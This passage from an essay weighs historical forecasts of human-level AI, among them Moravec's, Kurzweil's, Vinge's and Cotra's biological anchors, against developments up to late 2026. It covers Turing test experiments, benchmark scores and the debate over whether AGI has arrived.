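Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's report, answered the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. In another recent essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He mainly argues that the calculation gives a rough latest date, which new methods would only bring forward. If people could build AI by one very expensive route in 2050, somebody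 will probably have built it by then, either by that route or by a cheaper one.

A latest date of this kind holds only if the expensive route works, and Yudkowsky suspected that it didn't. He expected a model with GPT-3's design, however large, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. So far Karnofsky seems closer to right, since language models have gone well beyond GPT-4. But developers have also changed how they train these models, so nobody has tested exactly what Yudkowsky described.

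The two also disagreed about what past forecasts show. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", which holds that people always put AI thirty years ahead, and noted that Cotra had done so too. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, and that several people who had drawn on the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. He thought Moravec's forecast was impressively good compared with the usual attitude that AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. He was judging the version in Yudkowsky's essay, which put human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Moravec's own dates for intelligent robots were later.

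In a 2026 essay, Alexander examined how the method had done after nearly six years. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected "effective" computing power, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year. Their forecasts of how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper were close. Most of the error came from the algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Instead, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year.

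Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had studied least. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed that the computation needed for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three years. The true rate at the frontier was a halving every seven or eight months. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

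Yudkowsky had questioned Cotra's rate in 2021 because he found its implication hard to believe: that somebody using the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. If the gain were threefold each year, the factor for the ten years between 2006 and AlphaGo would be about 59,000.

As an example of how training might become cheaper, he mentioned "mixture of experts", a technique in which many smaller networks share the work of one large one. He was right that people would find cheaper methods, but he didn't expect this one to lead anywhere. Developers have since used it to build many of the leading models.

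Alexander does not think any of this amounts to the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from larger data centres and from improvements that forecasters can measure as a multiple of computing power. Cotra had averaged several disputed comparisons with biology, from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of animal evolution, but Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes her forecast.

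The growth rates matter much more. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured values into Davidson's model in 2025, its central date moved from 2043 to 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model for treating such rates as fixed numbers. If she had given each one a range, the model would have assigned more probability to early dates.

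## How the forecasts of machine intelligence compare with events

Some of the 1990s forecasts of machine intelligence have failed, because nothing like the predicted machine existed by the forecast date. Most of the others have dates between 2028 and 2040.

### The outcomes so far

Moravec's most specific forecasts about robots are in a 1999 article, *Rise of the Robots*. He expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with mental abilities like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He expected a freely moving machine with the intellect of a human being by 2040.

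| Forecaster | Claim | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | People have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed, unless "means" is read generously |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence arrives, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 or 2001 | A singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | A singularity | about 2008, or 2020 at the latest | Missed |
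| Moravec, 1988 | Robots reason far better than people, and see and move about as well | about 2038 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots with a lizard's abilities do simple chores | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving machine has a human intellect | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open, depends on definition |
| Legg, 2009 and 2023 | AI does the cognitive tasks that most people typically do (50% likely) | 2028 | Open, depends on definition |
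| Bostrom, 1998 and 2008 | Superintelligence is a serious possibility, but less than 50% likely | 2033 | Open |

Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023. *Is This the Singularity?*, an October 2026 essay, looks back at his forecast and describes the world as "on the verge" of losing its place to more capable machines. Vinge was at best a few years early, because he expected the human era to end shortly after people had the means to create superhuman intelligence. This is true even if the computers and methods of 2023 already were those means and only needed further work. His wider range does not end until 2030.

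Forecasts that give probabilities are harder to prove wrong. In 2009, Legg gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036 for human-level AI. If his probabilities formed a bell curve around the middle of that range, he put the chance of human-level AI existing by now at slightly under 50%, so its absence would be only weak evidence against his forecast. Bostrom's forecast is compatible with either outcome.

*Rise of the Robots*, Scientific American's 2008 update of the article, still predicted that Moravec's lizard-like robots would arrive by 2010. Moravec estimated that such a robot needed 20,000 MIPS, and a few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000. The robots' failure to appear is significant because Moravec was an expert in the field who ran a robot company, the forecast was only two years ahead, and the computing power existed.

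In the same article he argued that if computing power was enough, robots should match one animal after another as computers got faster. He would be proved wrong if people found animal or human skills that no robot could manage even with a computer as powerful as the whole brain. In 2008 he saw no evidence of them. By his own figures, the lack of robots as capable as lizards was such evidence, although a useful robot also needs a cheap body and great reliability. He reported that customers wanted six months without trouble, and rejected robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

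Moravec stopped giving interviews some years after 1999, but in 2026 he agreed to see Dan Kagan-Kans of *New York* magazine. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), he said his 1988 forecast was more or less on track and human-level AI would not take much longer. Huxiu, a Chinese news site that retold the interview, adds that he attributed his foresight partly to luck. He also said his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

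Kagan-Kans calls Moravec's method crude and notes that computing power grew unevenly after 1988, but concludes that the prediction was accurate. Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, written for the same interview, also assumes his "vindication". Events have supported Moravec's emphasis on computing power, but both verdicts are premature if they refer to a date, since 2028 has not arrived and in the book that year more likely refers to the hardware.

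Moravec's dates for intelligent robots have also been steadier than some people thought. According to an archive at Elon University, he told *Wired* in 1995 that robots could be as smart as people by 2040, and he gave the same year in 1999 and 2008. A member of a mailing list complained in 1999 that he had pushed AI back by ten to thirty years, from 2010 or 2030 to 2040, but the earlier dates were for computers, not robots.

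### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains well over a hundred predictions besides his famous one, in separate chapters on 2009 and 2019. Several people have graded them.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 in a 2010 report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86% were entirely or essentially correct.

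Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of AI forecasts that contained the spreadsheet error, got a much lower figure. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or to say they could not decide. Nine volunteers made 531 ratings, choosing true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false.

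Much of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads a prediction. Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer in 2009 would do 20 million billion calculations per second. The fastest one that year was less than a tenth as fast, but he argued that Google's network of computers counted as a supercomputer and was fast enough. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2010, the science journalist John Rennie complained that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove false. Some were clear enough, such as that people would create most text by speaking to a computer, but nearly everyone still typed in 2009.

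Getting about half right is still a respectable result over ten years, because many of the statements were quite specific. The 2019 set did worse. In 2020 Armstrong divided it into 105 statements for 34 volunteers to rate, and 24 of the volunteers rated every statement. More than half of the ratings were "false", the lowest grade. Armstrong found the volunteers through LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, so they were probably not hostile to this kind of forecasting.

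The grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions don't distinguish a prediction that came true in 2024 from one that never will. He expected people to control computers mostly by gesture and spoken conversation. This was false in 2019, but it became much less far-fetched once language models could hold a conversation. His usual mistake seems to have been predicting plausible technologies too early, and if he has made it again, human-level AI will arrive after 2029. The grades are only weak evidence for a later arrival, because few of the predictions were about general intelligence.

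One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 was that there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, but in versions that knowledgeable observers would not accept. This prediction fits 2025 rather well.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner has to work out which of two hidden partners is a person and which is a machine. OKDiario's *La lección de Alan Turing, pionero de la informática, en 1950* recounts his prediction that in about fifty years the average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

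In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. They agreed on a much harder test than Turing's:

- Three judges interview a computer and three people by text. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
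- The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Kapor argued that people understand one another through having bodies, emotions and experiences, and that a machine which had only read about these things would give itself away. He was predicting what would happen by 2029, not whether machines can ever think. AI Impacts left him out of its list of forecasters because he didn't make clear in his explanation whether he expects human-level AI at all.

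The best-known recent experiment is reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Nearly 300 people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa 3.1 56% of the time.

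Those figures depended on the researchers telling both models to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet slang. Without these instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that also lacked them, scored 21%, about the same as the 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Questioners are most likely to be fooled by a program that acts like an ordinary person, so the test partly measures acting ability.

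Even 36% satisfies Turing's condition, since questioners were then right only 64% of the time. His forecast therefore came true about 25 years late.

The result is weaker evidence about the bet, which is still open. If a program had a 73% chance of convincing each judge, and the judges decided independently, it would convince at least two out of three about 82% of the time. With a 36% chance, it would do so only 30% of the time. But a judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate, long enough to teach it a new game or return to something it said earlier, so a program that can pass as human in five minutes of small talk may still fail. Current models are also much better than GPT-4.5, so the 2025 experiment is a poor guide to how they would do.

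### How the progress came about

The language models in these experiments learned by backpropagation, which Bostrom had thought would not scale. AlexNet, which was also trained by backpropagation, won the ImageNet contest for labeling photographs in 2012. Bostrom had hoped that neuroscientists would know the brain's own learning rules by that year.

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet with their teacher at the University of Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton. It had 650,000 artificial neurons, far more than Bostrom's limit of a few thousand. They trained it for five or six days on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The right label was not among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

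Hinton had already helped to make backpropagation widely known in a 1986 paper. Many researchers at that time thought neural networks were a dead end, according to the National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). They had some reason to, because networks with many layers did not learn well.

One cause was that the error signal faded as it passed back through the network. Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and goes backwards, one layer at a time, to work out how much each connection contributed to it. At every layer it multiplies the signal by the slope of the neuron's response, which is how much the output changes for a small change in input. For the usual kind of neuron, that slope was at most one quarter. Unless large connection strengths made up for it, the signal could therefore shrink after ten layers to (1/4)^10, or about a millionth of its original size, and the early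 layers would learn almost nothing.

AlexNet used a simpler neuron, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. Its slope is one whenever it is active, so it does not shrink the signal. The team also switched off half of the neurons in some layers at random during training, which stopped the network from memorising individual photographs. These changes were small compared with discovering how the brain learns, but combined with fast graphics cards and a very large set of labelled images, they made an old method work.

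Bostrom's other objection was that backpropagation needs somebody to supply the right answers. People labelled the photographs used to train AlexNet. Language models avoid most of this work because they learn to predict the next word in a text, and the text already contains the answer. A trillion words of text therefore provide about a trillion exercises. Few people in 1997 would have guessed that enough of these exercises would teach a program to translate, write software and explain jokes.

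Bostrom was right that a few general learning rules, including learning from reward, would work better than knowledge entered by hand. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for good answers and correct solutions. These two methods are close to the "two or three" rules he expected, although they did not come from studying the brain.

Moravec also dismissed neural networks, the method that succeeded, even though Hinton was working a few metres from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Infobae reports that Moravec had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules for particular abilities. He told *New York* magazine that he was astonished to see Hinton's "silly" ideas pass the Turing test overnight. According to Huxiu, he compared early neural networks to a cargo cult, whose followers built bamboo control towers in the hope that aeroplanes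 would come. He thought that copying the outward form of a brain without understanding it would work no better.

This argument was reasonable but wrong. Nobody understood the brain well enough to copy it, but neural networks could learn without being accurate copies.

A forecaster who names a single missing discovery can therefore go wrong even when the general picture is sound. The learning method that AI needed already existed in 1997, but it looked like a failure because the computers, the data and several minor improvements were missing. In the year Bostrom had named, AlexNet showed that the method worked, but it could only label pictures. For human-level AI, developers still needed the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that lets a program relate each word in a passage to all the others at once. They also needed far more computing power and years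 of work on how to train with rewards.

The same could be true of today's favourite candidate, continual learning. Researchers may solve it with a new theory or find that an existing method is good enough once models are larger or have better ways of keeping notes.

### What systems could do in late 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about twelve hours. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the length grew about two hundredfold in just under three years, doubling about every four and a half months.

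In its May 2026 update, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Newer models may have much longer horizons. A long horizon does not show that a model can do a job, because the model still fails half the tasks of that length, and because METR's tasks have clear goals and checkable results, which much office work lacks.

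ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out something unfamiliar, using small interactive puzzles without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for Astra, using the same surrounding software that it uses for every company's models.

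It also reported 99.9% for Astra with different software, which included features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as a puzzle goes on. The first figure is the fair comparison with other models. The 99.9% score suggests that many of Astra's failures came from losing track of what it had already learned, and that people can fix much of this without changing the model.

Research is a harder test, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for a leading machine learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are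 a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, Yudkowsky's 2021 calculation assumed that machines would do this kind of work by themselves.

Models have done better in mathematics, where other people can check a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If the Navier–Stokes result holds up, a machine has solved a problem that many mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. That would be superhuman performance in one field, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it in practically every field.

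Machines also do much of the programming at AI companies. *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's statement that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how much of the thinking the models did.

Forecasters have reacted to these results. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (November 2026), jefftk reported that the AI Futures Project now expected an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, to start in 2027. If that is right, Vinge's range could still prove correct, and superintelligence could arrive before 2033. But this is another forecast, so it doesn't show that the older ones have come true.

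### Whether human-level AI has arrived

Some researchers say that artificial general intelligence has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that generality was the important step. Earlier programs did one task, while language models could attempt almost any task described to them, including ones their makers had not planned for. They compared the models of 2023 to the first general-purpose computers, which were slow and unreliable but already belonged to the same class as later ones.

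Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the case again in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth across many kinds of thinking. By their definition, a machine doesn't have to think the way people do, be perfect or know everything. No person is perfect or knows everything either, since people make mistakes and forget things, and no physicist is also a leading novelist. The paper cites the Turing test results, among others, as evidence that current models meet this definition.

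The argument is strongest against critics who demand more from a machine than from a person. It is weaker as a general comparison because it takes abilities one at a time. An ordinary employee may know much less than a language model but still learn the job, remember last month's mistakes and notice when a project is going wrong. Employers depend on these abilities, and a definition based on breadth can easily give them too little weight.

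The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, denied in September 2026 that Astra was AGI. In 2022 he had defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. By that standard, one serious weakness in reliability disqualifies a system, however well it does elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had just published Astra's near-perfect score, also said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It thinks of general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and one set of puzzles can test only part of that.

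*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposed a score to settle disputes over whether AI has reached human level. It defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided this into ten abilities that psychologists measure in people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored almost zero on storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so the totals are out of date, but the uneven scores explain how someone can find a model brilliant in conversation and still deny that it has reached human level.

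In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. "Emerging" AGI matches an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and they put the chatbots of 2023 at that level. "Competent" AGI must do as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks. On this scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that some form of AGI existed in 2023, though their critics were also right that it could not yet do most people's jobs.

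Whether several of the forecasts in the table count as correct depends on the definition used. If broad conversational ability is enough, Kurzweil has a good claim to have been early with his 2029 date, but the stricter test he agreed with Kapor has not taken place. Current models can mostly do the tasks that Legg's "minimal AGI" requires when the tasks are short and someone else has set them up. They do less well at work that lasts for months, which is a large part of what people are paid for.

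Human-level machine intelligence, meaning the ability to do most intellectual work about as well as people do, had therefore probably not arrived by late 2026. The rejected research papers and Astra's score on unfamiliar puzzles without special help are evidence against it. But the gap is far narrower than it was in the late 1990s.
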